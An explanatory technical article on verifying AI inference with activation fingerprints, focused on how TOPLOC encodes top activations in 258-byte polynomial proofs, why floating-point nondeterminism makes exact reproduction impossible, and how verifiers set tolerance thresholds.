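# Activation fingerprints and locality-sensitive hashing for cheap verification of AI inference

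## Why a provider's answer can be rechecked but not reproduced exactly

An activation fingerprint is a short record of the numbers a language model computes internally while producing text. A company that runs a model for other people can send this record with each answer. Anyone with a copy of the same model can then recompute the numbers and check whether the two sets agree closely enough. This is meant to catch a company that sells access to one model but runs a cheaper or altered one. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), and other groups have since proposed alternatives.

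The demand for such checks comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training, for anyone to download. These models are often hard to run. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ventor-QTest* that the developer's guide for Kimi K2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives 16 data-center GPUs as the smallest workable setup for long inputs. So most users send their prompts to a company that has the hardware, called the provider. The verifier is anyone who holds the agreed weights and rechecks the provider's work, such as a customer with spare GPUs, an auditor, or a rival provider.

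The weights of a 70-billion-weight open model take up 140 gigabytes in bf16, a number format that uses 16 bits per weight, so a provider needs at least two GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If the provider quantizes the weights, rounding them to 4 bits each, they shrink to about 35 gigabytes and fit on one GPU, with room left over for more customers. A customer who ordered the bf16 model still pays the same price, and the response still carries the full model's name because the provider's own software fills in that field.

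### Why reading the answers is weak evidence

Besides quantizing the weights, a provider can save money by compressing the KV cache, which stores intermediate values from earlier tokens for the model to reuse with each new one. Ong and colleagues list other possible changes, including pruned, merged or distilled weights and a hidden system prompt, which is a set of instructions the provider puts before the customer's text, perhaps to promote commercial interests. The most direct way to save is to serve a different model, such as the 8-billion-weight model in place of the 70-billion-weight one from the same family.

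There is some evidence that providers don't always serve the model they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited "shadow APIs", resellers that offer models like GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 in places where the official service is unavailable. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a test of model identity and 3 more deviated substantially from the official model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37 percent through each of the three resellers. These models are closed, so outsiders couldn't recheck the answers against the weights. Wu and colleagues compared DeepSeek's official service with six third-party routes to the same open-weight model, and all six gave measurably different distributions of answers.

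Software bugs and honest differences in setup can change a model's output as fraud does. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that some vendors of Kimi K2 reached only 61 to 72 percent similarity to a reference implementation in how the model called tools. It also cites a bug in Anthropic's own service that went unnoticed for weeks while the model inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Moonshot AI has since released a tool that lets users test third-party deployments of its models. The company writes in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that it "learned the hard way" that publishing a model is half the job.

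All of these audits work from the returned text, which is weak evidence in the case of the 4-bit copy. Wu and colleagues state that their test can detect a difference but not identify its cause. In their results, the route listed as an 8-bit deployment deviated least of the six, so nobody could infer the number of bits from the score.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the usual text-based checks on 8-bit copies of well-known models. They trained classifiers to tell an original model's writing from its copy's. Classifiers of this type separate different model families with about 98 percent accuracy, but on the copies they scored between 48.7 and 51.7 percent, about what guessing would give. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either. The models could name their family and developer, but direct questions about size or quantization succeeded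 less than 5 percent of the time, and a system prompt can make a model give a false name.

Quantized models also score nearly the same as the originals on benchmarks, so a customer would have to run many questions to notice the difference. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the copy scored higher, 33.2 percent to 29.6. A 4-bit copy generally strays further from the original than an 8-bit one, but *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) found an average loss of 1 to 3 percent per task from 8-bit integer quantization and a similar loss with 4-bit weights.

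All this assumes a provider who isn't trying to hide anything. A dishonest provider can send only some of the traffic to the cheaper copy. Cai and colleagues simulated this and found that a statistical test comparing text samples from two sources did no better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from an 8-bit copy. The provider can also watch for well-known benchmark questions, send those to the real model, and use the substitute for everything else.

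A check gets a stronger signal from values closer to the model's internal arithmetic. Cai and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens are much more informative than the tokens themselves, though few providers expose those probabilities in full. Activations are closer to the internal arithmetic than the probabilities are.

### Rechecking a finished text in one pass

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta). The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens (the attention step), does further arithmetic, and outputs a new vector of the same length for every token. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. After the last layer, a matrix multiplication converts the activation into a score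 for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks the next token from those scores. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the token with the highest score, so in principle it involves no randomness.

Suppose the prompt has 500 tokens and the answer has 1,000. The provider's GPU processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, called the prefill, which produces the first token of the answer. It then decodes the other 999 tokens one pass at a time, because each pass needs the token produced by the previous one. Each decoding pass reads all the model's weights from the GPU's memory but does only a small amount of arithmetic with them, so memory speed limits decoding and the processor is idle most of the time.

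The verifier can work faster than the provider because it already has the whole answer. Attention at each position uses only that token and earlier ones, so the activation at position 700 depends only on tokens 1 to 700. The verifier can therefore feed all 1,500 tokens through the model at once, as if they were a prompt, and compute in a single prefill the activations that the provider computed one token at a time. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput gain at three to five times. The gain isn't larger because a busy provider decodes for many customers together and shares each memory read among them.

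To recheck an answer, the verifier needs the agreed weights, the answer, and the exact prompt tokens the model received. If the provider added a hidden system prompt at the start, the verifier's input lacks those tokens, and its activations at every later position differ from the provider's. An accidental mismatch has the same effect. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard prompt template of Llama 3.2 inserts today's date. When the experiments ran past midnight, the change of date alone caused an apparent disagreement between GPUs of up to 37.6 percent, where there should have been none.

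What the verifier does not do is choose any tokens. The text is fixed, and the only thing under test is whether the agreed model, reading that text, has the activations that the provider reported. (It follows that the recheck can't establish that the model wrote the text in the first place. Karvonen and colleagues describe this as proof of reconstructability, as opposed to proof of generation.)

### Why two honest runs differ

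Cai and colleagues tried a more obvious check, which was to run the same prompt through their own copy of the model with greedy decoding and compare the two texts. They tested two small models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on 100 prompts, and the output from the commercial services never matched their own exactly.

Differences between the providers' software and theirs could explain some of that. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines made a cleaner measurement in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). They gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per answer. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992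 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

A provider's answer can't be reproduced exactly because computers round numbers. A computer stores a number such as an activation in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a mantissa that holds the digits. A format with fewer mantissa bits has wider gaps between the numbers it can represent.

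| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Gap between neighbors just above 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| fp16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.25 |
| fp32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | about 0.00003 |

In bf16 the number 256 has the bits 0 10000111 0000000, and the next number up, with the last mantissa bit set, is 258. There is no 257. Now add 256, 1 and 1, rounding after each addition as the hardware must:

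- (256 + 1) + 1: the first sum is 257, exactly halfway between two neighbors. The standard rule resolves ties in favor of the neighbor whose last mantissa bit is 0, which is 256. Adding the second 1 does the same thing again, and the result is 256.
- 256 + (1 + 1): the first sum is 2, which bf16 represents exactly, and 256 + 2 = 258.

Floating-point addition isn't associative, so the result of a long sum depends on its order. Wider formats reduce the problem but don't remove it. In fp32, both orders in the example above give 258, but the results differ again if 256 is replaced with 16,777,216. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give a case with smaller numbers, in which the fp32 sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 depends on whether −0.1 or 0.2 is added to 0.1 first. GPUs usually keep the running total in a wide format and round to bf16 only at the end, so each addition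 introduces less error than in the bf16 example. But each element of an activation depends on sums with thousands of terms, in layer after layer.

Two runs can differ if they add the same numbers in a different order, but sources disagree about why the order would change. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to thread scheduling, in which a GPU runs many calculations at once and adds the results in the order they finish. Thinking Machines rejects this explanation and offers a more mundane one. Multiplying the same two matrices on the same GPU 1,000 times gives the same result to the last bit every time, and the usual operations in a model's forward pass don't add results in the order they finish. I think the repeated multiplication shows that Thinking Machines is right, at least for a single GPU.

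The variation comes from other customers' requests. A provider's server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. GPU programs (kernels) split up their sums differently for small and large batches to keep the whole chip occupied, so the order of addition for the same prompt can change with the server's load. When Thinking Machines swapped in kernels that keep the order fixed at any batch size, all 1,000 answers came out identical.

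Such fixed kernels help only when the provider and verifier run the same software on the same type of GPU, which they often won't. Math libraries select different kernels for different GPUs. Cooper and colleagues ran the same automatic search for the fastest kernel settings on three Nvidia GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100, and it chose the same settings on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the result for 1 of the 9. Tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the multiplying, also round intermediate results in ways that Nvidia doesn't document and that change between GPU generations.

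Splitting a model over several GPUs adds another source of noise, since each GPU computes part of a sum and the parts then have to be added together. Yuan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics problems, using greedy decoding and 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 combinations was about 9 percentage points in bf16 and zero in fp32.

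Mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen3-235B have another source of variation. A router sends each token to a few specialized sub-networks, called experts, and each expert may have room for only a limited number of tokens at a time. Karvonen and colleagues note that a token's experts can therefore depend on which other users' requests are in the batch. Changing an expert replaces part of the calculation, so it can affect the result much more than a rounding error.

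Even a verifier with the provider's exact GPU and software should expect small numerical differences, because it processes the answer in a prefill, while the provider generated it one token at a time. A prefill over 1,500 tokens and a decode step for one token involve matrices of different shapes, so they generally use different kernels and add numbers in different orders.

Differences this small can change Feynman's birthplace in an answer because the top two candidates for the next token are sometimes nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show two bf16 runs of the same prompt at the token where they diverge. In one run, "know" leads "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 percent, and in the other, "have" leads by 46.65 to 46.64 percent. Cooper and colleagues measured how often near-ties occur. Changing the GPU shifted the odds between the top two candidates by a median of about 6 percent in bf16, and at roughly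 one position in a hundred the two were already within about 10 percent of each other. An answer of several hundred tokens will therefore contain a few near-ties. Once one token differs, the two runs are continuing different texts, so comparing them any further is pointless.

A verifier avoids this problem by rechecking the finished text. If the provider's run was one of the 8 that produced "New York City", the verifier feeds in "New York City" and gets the activations for that sentence, so a flipped token can't change the ones after it. The activations at each position still contain rounding noise, but Ong and colleagues found that it grows only moderately, even over 2,000 tokens.

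### A hash that tolerates small differences

The provider's record has to be much smaller than the full set of activations, which would take too much storage. Ong and colleagues estimate that the last-layer activations for 100,000 exchanges of 4,096 tokens with Llama 3.1 70B would take up 6.7 terabytes.

The standard tool for that job is a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which reduces any file to 32 bytes. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, which makes hashes well suited to checking downloads. An earlier scheme, VeriSplit, applied such hashes to part of the activations, but Ong and colleagues object that the scheme can't handle the way GPUs compute.

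Cooper and colleagues' measurements show why a verifier can't rely on cryptographic hashes to compare results from different GPUs. They ran seven matrix multiplications with identical inputs on three types of GPU, using fp32, which rounds far more finely than bf16. None of the seven results was identical to the last bit on all three. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88 to 99 percent of the elements differed, though never by more than about five millionths of the output's scale. Even differences this small change the hash, so the verifier can't tell them from the use of a different model. Closer agreement between the machines wouldn't help much. If each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation matched with 99 percent probability, independently of the rest, all of them would match about once in 10^18 attempts.

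Locality-sensitive hashing starts from the opposite requirement, that similar inputs *should* collide. Piotr Indyk and Rajeev Motwani introduced it in 1998, as *Lower bounds on Locality Sensitive Hashing* recounts, for finding near neighbors in large collections of data. The usual definition, here in the notation of *Experimental Analysis of Locality Sensitive Hashing Techniques* (2020), concerns a family of hash functions from which one picks a function h at random. The family is (R, cR, p₁, p₂)-sensitive if, for any two points x and y:

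- when the distance between x and y is at most R, the probability that h(x) = h(y) is at least p₁;
- when the distance is greater than cR, that probability is at most p₂.

Here c is greater than 1 and p₁ is greater than p₂, so close points are more likely to get the same hash than distant points are. The definition sets no bound for pairs in between.

A simple locality-sensitive hash family divides the number line into boxes 8 units wide, shifts them all by the same random amount, and hashes each number to the box it lands in. Two numbers 2 apart, like the 256 and 258 from the bf16 sum, share a box unless an edge falls between them, which has probability 2/8, so they collide with probability 3/4. Two numbers 7 apart collide with probability 1/8, and numbers 8 or more apart never do. With R = 2 and c = 3, this family is (2, 6, 3/4, 1/4)-sensitive.

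A single comparison is unreliable, because an honest pair lands in different boxes about a quarter of the time. Over 128 independently placed rulers, though, the pair 2 apart should match on about 96 and the pair 7 apart on about 16, so a cutoff anywhere near the middle will separate them.

TOPLOC's name includes the term, but TOPLOC uses it more loosely, with no random family of functions and no proven p₁ and p₂. It stores selected activation values in compact form, and the verifier measures how far they are from the recomputed ones. The error rate therefore has to be measured by experiment. The check works only if a cheaper model shifts the activations by more than the noise among honest machines, and it catches the 4-bit copy only if that copy's shift is large enough. The tolerance also creates a weakness. A cryptographic hash makes it infeasible to find a second input that passes, but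 a locality-sensitive hash accepts a range of nearby inputs by design, so a dishonest provider can search that range for one that takes less computation to produce.

Activation-fingerprint schemes differ in which numbers they keep and how they measure distance, but they all go through the same steps:

1. Record. While generating the answer, the provider compresses some of the activations, typically those of the last layer, into a fingerprint and sends it with the text. For 32 tokens from Llama 3.1 8B, TOPLOC's 258 bytes stand in for 262 kilobytes of raw activations.
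2. Recompute. The verifier runs the prompt and the answer through the agreed weights in one prefill and takes the activations from the same layer and positions.
3. Compare. The verifier measures how far the recomputed values lie from the fingerprint and accepts the answer if the difference stays below a tolerance threshold, the most that the verifier is willing to put down to numerical noise.

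## How TOPLOC turns activations into a 258-byte proof

TOPLOC fingerprints the last hidden state, the activation that leaves the final layer. Every earlier layer feeds into that vector, so a change to the weights, the precision or the prompt generally changes it. The scheme doesn't cover later steps. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), an announcement from the company where Ong and colleagues built TOPLOC, acknowledges that the original version can't detect changes in how the provider picks tokens from the model's scores.

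While the model decodes, the provider's software saves the last hidden state of each new token. After every 32 tokens, it joins the 32 vectors end to end, selects the 128 entries with the largest absolute values, and encodes their positions and values in 258 bytes. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is 128 of 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries, or about one in a thousand. The prompt gets its own record, made from the prefill activations, and any tokens left over at the end get another. The 1,000-token answer from the earlier example therefore comes with 33 records.

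Ong and colleagues call each record a proof, or a "digital fingerprint" in their summary for lay readers. The record is statistical evidence, not a mathematical proof.

The selection runs over all 32 vectors together, so the number of entries taken from each token varies. The average is four, but a token whose activation has no large entries contributes none.

### Why TOPLOC keeps the largest entries

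Rounding noise distorts small entries the most because of how a transformer builds up its activations. Each layer adds a correction to the vector it receives after the attention step and another after the feed-forward step, so the vector is a running total, known as the residual stream. When a correction nearly cancels an existing entry, the result is small and most of it is rounding error. Numerical analysts call this catastrophic cancellation.

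Suppose an entry is 1 and a layer adds roughly −1. The provider's GPU rounds the added value to −1, and the verifier's rounds it to −0.99609375, the neighboring bf16 number. These values differ by only 0.4 percent, but the sums are 0 and 0.00390625. If the entry is 20 instead, both machines get 19, because bf16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart and both sums round to 19.

Ong and colleagues attribute most of the errors in bf16 runs to exact zeros of this kind, which appear in one run and not in another. They are easy to spot in the exponent bits because bf16 stores zero with an exponent field of 0, while 0.00390625 has an exponent field of 119. Ordinary rounding usually leaves the exponent unchanged and shifts it by one when a number crosses a power of two, as from 1.9921875 to its neighbor 2.

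Ong and colleagues tested whether large entries are more stable by running 2,000 queries through Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the activation of the 2,048th generated token with the one a prefill produces for the same token, and counted how many exponents differed among the k largest entries. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Entries kept per query (k) | Exponents compared | Disagreements | Share | Off by 100 or more |
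|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 128,000 | 1,027 | 0.80% | 0 |
| 128 | 256,000 | 1,307 | 0.51% | 1 |
| 256 | 512,000 | 9,870 | 1.93% | 1 |
| 512 | 1,024,000 | 21,276 | 2.08% | 1 |
| 1,024 | 2,048,000 | 24,877 | 1.21% | 2 |
| 2,048 | 4,096,000 | 98,917 | 2.41% | 6 |
| 4,096 (all) | 8,192,000 | 696,845 | 8.51% | 16,071 |

About one exponent in 200 disagreed among the top 128 entries, compared with about one in 12 across all 4,096. Of the 1,307 disagreements in the top 128, all but 17 were by a single step. Cancellation caused 16,071 jumps of 100 or more, and 16,065 of them were in the smaller half of each vector.

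The share generally rises with k, but it falls between 64 and 128 and again between 512 and 1,024. This is probably because single-step errors happen to numbers close to a power of two, and some ranges of rank contain more of those numbers than others. The general trend still supports choosing large entries, and Ong and colleagues also found it in Google's Gemma 2 9B and Prime Intellect's own 10-billion-weight INTELLECT-1. With every entry included, around 30 percent of the exponents were wrong in the worst Llama query, compared with less than 20 percent in the worst query for each of the other two models.

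This experiment took the top 128 of one token's 4,096 entries, or the top 3 percent. A real proof takes the top 0.1 percent of the entries from 32 tokens, so its values should be at least as stable, although these counts don't measure that directly.

The two machines may also disagree about which entries belong in the top k. This is a bigger problem when k is small, because entries near the cutoff make up a larger share of the set. In the worst Llama query, about 15 percent of the entries failed to match at the smallest values of k. The mismatch shrinks as k grows and reaches zero when k includes the whole vector. The typical mismatch was about a tenth of the worst one. Each extra entry also adds two bytes to the proof, so 128 looks like a reasonable compromise between the two kinds of error and the proof's size.

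When the exponents agree, the verifier can compare the mantissas. A bf16 mantissa has 7 bits, giving values from 0 to 127, and one step changes the number by less than 0.8 percent. Ong and colleagues tracked the top 128 entries over 2,000 tokens of output. In a typical query, the average mantissa difference rose from about 0.8 steps to about 1.4, slowly enough that one tolerance threshold works for both early and late tokens. In the worst queries, the average reached up to about 25 steps at some positions.

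### Shrinking the positions

The provider now has 128 positions and 128 values. In a list, the positions would take up twice as much space as the values, because each position needs 4 bytes and each bf16 value needs 2. Positions need 4 bytes because a proof for a prompt covers the whole prompt at once, so Ong and colleagues allow for up to 4 billion entries.

The verifier recomputes the activations and finds the positions of the largest entries itself, so it only needs a way to look up the provider's value at a given position, which a polynomial can provide. Just as two points determine a line, any 128 points with different x-coordinates determine exactly one polynomial of degree 127 or less, and 128 coefficients describe it completely. The provider uses the positions as x-coordinates and the values as y-coordinates, then sends only the coefficients.

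Interpolating a polynomial of such high degree in floating point would bring back the rounding errors that the scheme is designed to avoid. TOPLOC therefore treats each value's 16 bits as a whole number, so the bf16 number 256 becomes 17,280 and its neighbor 258 becomes 17,281. All further arithmetic uses integers modulo a fixed number, keeping only the remainder after division by it. This makes the results exact and lets every coefficient fit in two bytes.

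The positions have to fit in the same range, but there are 131,072 possible positions, which is too many. So the provider divides each position by some number m and keeps the remainder. This works only if the 128 remainders are all different, because a polynomial can't have two values at the same x. When they are, m is called an injective modulus for that set of positions. To find one, the provider starts with a large m and checks the remainders for duplicates. If there are any, it subtracts 1 from m and tries again. In the version in Ong and colleagues' appendix, the search runs from 65,536 down to 32,769. The provider has to include m in the proof so the verifier can reduce its own positions the same way.

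### A toy proof modulo 17

Take a small case with k = 3, where the largest entries are at positions 5, 19 and 41, and their values as whole numbers are 10, 3 and 6. The search starts at 17. The remainders are 5, 2 and 7, all different, so m = 17. (If the third position had been 22 instead of 41, both 5 and 22 would have left 5, and the search would have moved on to 16.)

The provider needs a polynomial through (2, 3), (5, 10) and (7, 6), with all arithmetic modulo 17. Ong and colleagues use Newton's method, which adds one point at a time:

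1. Start with the constant 3, which is correct at x = 2.
2. Add a(x − 2), which is zero at x = 2 and so leaves the first point alone. At x = 5 the total has to be 10, so 3a = 7. The answer is a = 8, because 3 × 8 = 24 leaves 7.
3. Add b(x − 2)(x − 5), which is zero at both earlier points. At x = 7 the total has to be 6, so 43 + 10b must leave 6. This gives b = 15, because 43 + 150 = 193 leaves 6.

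Multiplying out and reducing gives P(x) = 15x² + 5x + 1. The proof consists of the modulus 17 and the coefficients 1, 5 and 15, and doesn't include the original positions.

Now the verifier recomputes the activations with slightly different rounding. Its three largest entries are at positions 5, 19 and 20, with values 11, 3 and 6. The entry at position 41 has just dropped out of the top three, and the one at position 20 has replaced it. The verifier reduces its positions modulo 17 and evaluates the polynomial at each:

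- Position 5 stays 5, and P(5) = 10. The verifier has 11, which is close.
- Position 19 becomes 2, and P(2) = 3, an exact match.
- Position 20 becomes 3, and P(3) = 15. The verifier has 6.

The 15 is meaningless because the provider never encoded a value at x = 3. A polynomial has a value at every x, and this one happens to equal 15 there. The verifier can't tell from the proof that position 20 was missing from the provider's list.

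In a full-size proof, a meaningless value can fall anywhere in the 16-bit range, so its exponent bits match the verifier's about once in 256 times. An entry that appears only in the verifier's top 128 therefore nearly always looks like an exponent error, as a cancellation would. Honest runs produce some of these mismatches, so the acceptance thresholds must allow for them.

### The modulus in the released code

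Newton's method requires division, as when solving 3a = 7. Division always works modulo a prime such as 17, but it can fail modulo an even number. For example, there is no whole number a for which 2a leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 16. The polynomial arithmetic therefore can't run modulo 65,536, where the search in the appendix starts.

The library that Ong and colleagues released uses the prime 65,497 as its modulus. Its documentation includes a small example with random numbers in place of real activations, using 16 entries per token, 3 tokens per batch and k = 4. The second proof in the example is the ten bytes ff d9 cb b8 9a f1 86 25 54 a0 in hexadecimal. The first two bytes are the modulus, 65,497, and the other eight are four coefficients, starting with the constant: 52,152, 39,665, 34,341 and 21,664.

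At x = 2, the polynomial equals 442,158, which is 49,176 modulo 65,497. The 16 bits of 49,176 represent −2.375 in bf16, a plausible extreme value among 48 draws from a normal distribution. Three other positions give similar results. Ong and colleagues then simulate numerical noise by multiplying every activation by 1.01 and check the original proofs against the scaled activations.

| Position (0 to 47) | Token | Value in the proof | After multiplying by 1.01, in bf16 | Mantissa steps apart |
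|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | first | −2.375 | −2.40625 | 2 |
| 6 | first | −1.78125 | −1.796875 | 2 |
| 35 | third | −2.546875 | −2.578125 | 2 |
| 44 | third | 2.53125 | 2.5625 | 2 |

The documentation reports four matching exponents and a mean mantissa error of 2 for this proof, which agrees with the table. The example also confirms that the library selects numbers by absolute value, since three of the four are negative, and that it pools the tokens in a batch, since the second token has no entry in the proof.

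All five sample proofs begin with 65,497, even though their positions never exceed 79 and any modulus in the range would have kept them distinct. The library's search therefore evidently starts at 65,497, which prevents two positions from colliding in the polynomial arithmetic. If m were 65,536, a position of 65,500 would stay unchanged, but the polynomial arithmetic would reduce it to 3, making it indistinguishable from the real position 3.

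For Llama 3.1 8B, 65,536 would also be a poor first guess because it equals 16 × 4,096. Two entries would collide whenever the same coordinate was large in two tokens 16 places apart. With 65,497, entries from those tokens would collide only if their coordinates were also 39 apart, which is less likely to happen systematically. If the large entries were scattered at random through a long prompt, the first candidate would avoid collisions nearly nine times out of ten.

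When 65,497 doesn't work, the search moves to 65,496, which is even. Division modulo 65,496 would fail for many sets of positions, so presumably only the reduction of the positions uses the smaller number and the polynomial arithmetic stays modulo 65,497.

A modulus of 65,497 can't represent the 39 largest 16-bit numbers, 65,497 to 65,535. No numeric values are lost, because in bf16 all 39 are codes for "not a number", the result of an invalid operation such as zero divided by zero.

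### Where the saving comes from

The proof holds 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each and a 2-byte modulus:

128 × 2 + 2 = 258 bytes

The full activations for the same 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B would take

32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes,

about 1,016 times as much. The abstract by Ong and colleagues credits the polynomial encoding with this thousandfold reduction, but most of it comes from throwing away all but 128 entries. A plain list of those entries, with 4 bytes for each position and 2 for each value, would take 768 bytes, already 341 times smaller than the full activations. The polynomial then saves another factor of three. Against a tighter list with 17 bits per position, which is enough for 131,072 entries, it would save only about half.

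The size of the proof depends on k, not on the model. Llama 3.1 70B has vectors of 8,192 numbers, twice as long as the 8B model's, but its proofs are still 258 bytes per 32 tokens. Storing raw activations for the archive of 100,000 exchanges would take 6.7 terabytes, while the proofs for the same tokens take about 3.3 gigabytes. The 1,000-token answer needs 8,514 bytes, including the proof for the prompt.

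Building the polynomial from 128 points with Newton's method takes 8,128 divisions, which is negligible compared with the work of running a model with billions of weights on 32 tokens.

### In what sense it is a locality-sensitive hash

TOPLOC's proofs don't tend to match when the inputs are close, unlike the box numbers in the earlier ruler example. Suppose a second honest provider in the toy case computes 11 instead of 10 at position 5. Its polynomial is 12x² + 15x + 10, while the first provider's was 15x² + 5x + 1. The smallest possible change in one value has changed every coefficient, so anyone comparing the proofs byte by byte would conclude that the providers had run different models.

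The tolerance appears only when the verifier evaluates the polynomial. The two polynomials give 10 and 11 at x = 5, and they agree exactly at x = 2 and x = 7. TOPLOC compares a proof with a full set of recomputed activations, never with another proof, so "locality-sensitive" fits the whole procedure better than it fits the 258 bytes. Someone who has two providers' proofs but not the model can't use TOPLOC to check whether the two agree.

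### Why it isn't a polynomial commitment

Cryptographers use a similar-sounding tool called a polynomial commitment. (The first version of the TOPLOC paper even called its proofs "commits".) A commitment is a short value that fixes data in advance, so that nobody can change the data later without being noticed. With a polynomial commitment, the sender fixes an entire polynomial and can later prove its value at any chosen point. The cryptography makes it infeasible to prove two different values at the same point.

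*NanoZK* (2026) applies such a commitment to a model's activations. For each layer, the provider commits to the activation without revealing it, then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the layer's computation used that activation. The proof reveals nothing about the activation's values. A chain of SHA-256 hashes links each layer's commitment to the previous one, so the provider can't swap in a different activation between layers.

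TOPLOC has no such machinery. The provider sends every coefficient in the open, and anyone can evaluate the polynomial at any point. Nothing in the mathematics connects the polynomial to a model, so a provider could make up 128 positions and values, interpolate them, and get a well-formed proof. The other 130,944 entries could be anything. The polynomial compresses the data but adds no security, so a plain list of the same positions and values would be just as hard to forge. A made-up proof fails only because the verifier runs the model and gets different numbers.

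A commitment to the exact activations would not work for TOPLOC's verifier, because rounding noise would cause mismatches, as it does with a cryptographic hash.

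## How the verifier decides, and where the thresholds come from

After its prefill, the verifier has the last hidden states of the 32 tokens that a TOPLOC proof covers. The remaining steps take little computing:

1. Take the 128 entries with the largest absolute values in the verifier's own activations.
2. Reduce each of their positions by the modulus in the proof and evaluate the provider's polynomial there. The result is a 16-bit number that should be the provider's value at that position.
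3. Split the provider's value and the verifier's into exponent and mantissa.
4. Where the exponents differ, count an exponent mismatch. Where they agree, note how many steps apart the mantissas are.
5. Add up the mismatches, and calculate the mean and the median of the mantissa differences.

The proof passes if none of the three results exceeds its threshold. Users of Ong and colleagues' library have to make this comparison themselves. The library returns the number of exponents that match, not the number that differ, so a limit of 38 mismatches means at least 90 matches.

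The toy proof modulo 17 shows what happens when the two sides pick different entries. Its values are too small for the bf16 layout, so we define the exponent as the value divided by 4, rounded down, and the mantissa as the remainder.

| Verifier's position | Provider's value (exponent, mantissa) | Verifier's value (exponent, mantissa) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 (2, 2) | 11 (2, 3) | mantissas 1 step apart |
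| 19 | 3 (0, 3) | 3 (0, 3) | mantissas equal |
| 20 | 15 (3, 3) | 6 (1, 2) | exponent mismatch |

The check gives one exponent mismatch, and the mean and median mantissa differences are both 0.5. Position 41, which was only in the provider's top three, isn't counted because the verifier never evaluates the polynomial there. A difference of one entry between the two lists therefore counts as one mismatch, not two.

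Suppose that, in a full-size proof, the verifier's extra entry is 19, which has an exponent field of 131, and the polynomial gives 40,000 at that position. The 16 bits of 40,000, read as bf16, have an exponent field of 56 and represent about −6 × 10⁻²². The exponents agree by chance in one case in 256, and even then the mantissas will be about 43 steps apart on average. A proof made of random numbers should get about 127 of its 128 exponents wrong.

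A harmless rounding step across a power of two adds just as much to the exponent count as 19 against −6 × 10⁻²² does.

### What the thresholds allow

Ong and colleagues give one set of thresholds for bf16 and another for fp32.

| | bf16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent mismatches, out of 128 | 38 | 8 |
| Mean mantissa difference, in steps | 10 | 256 |
| Median mantissa difference, in steps | 8 | 128 |
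| Mean threshold as a share of the value | 4 to 8% | 0.0015 to 0.003% |

The fp32 limits on the mantissa are about 2,500 times stricter than the bf16 limits, even though they are larger numbers, because an fp32 mantissa has 8.4 million steps and a bf16 mantissa has 128. A difference of 256 steps doesn't fit in 7 bits, so a proof for fp32 must store more than 16 bits per value. The 258-byte figure is for bf16.

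In bf16, 38 of the 128 entries may disagree by any amount. The other 90 may differ by 10 steps on average, which is about 8 percent for a value just above a power of two and 4 percent for a value just below the next one. The median has its own threshold, so a proof with every mantissa off by 9 steps would pass on the mean but fail on the median. If a few mantissas were off by 100 steps and the rest were exact, the median would be zero, and only the mean could reveal the errors.

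In the library's example, which multiplies every activation by 1.01, all five proofs have a mean difference of 1 to 2 steps. Multiplying by 1.03 would also pass, since it would shift each mantissa by about 4 to 8 steps and typically push only about one entry in 20 past a power of two. The mean threshold is at least seven times the typical drift of honest runs, which is 0.8 to 1.4 steps, and a dishonest provider can try to exploit that gap.

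### The worst honest runs

The thresholds are this wide because of the worst honest runs. Ong and colleagues generated answers on one setup and checked them on another, varying the GPU (Nvidia's A100 data-center chip or its RTX 4090 gaming card), the number of GPUs sharing the model, and which of three implementations of attention they used. The worst honest proof had 28 exponent mismatches. Most of these were probably entries missing from the provider's top 128, because entries of that size disagreed on the exponent only about once in 200 times in the earlier experiment.

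The limit of 38 is 10 above the worst case. The margin for the mantissas is harder to judge. In the worst queries of the 2,000-token experiment, the average difference at a single token reached about 25 steps, compared with a limit of 10. A proof covers 32 tokens, which reduces the effect of one token with a large difference, but a token with unusually large activations also contributes more than an equal share of the 128 entries.

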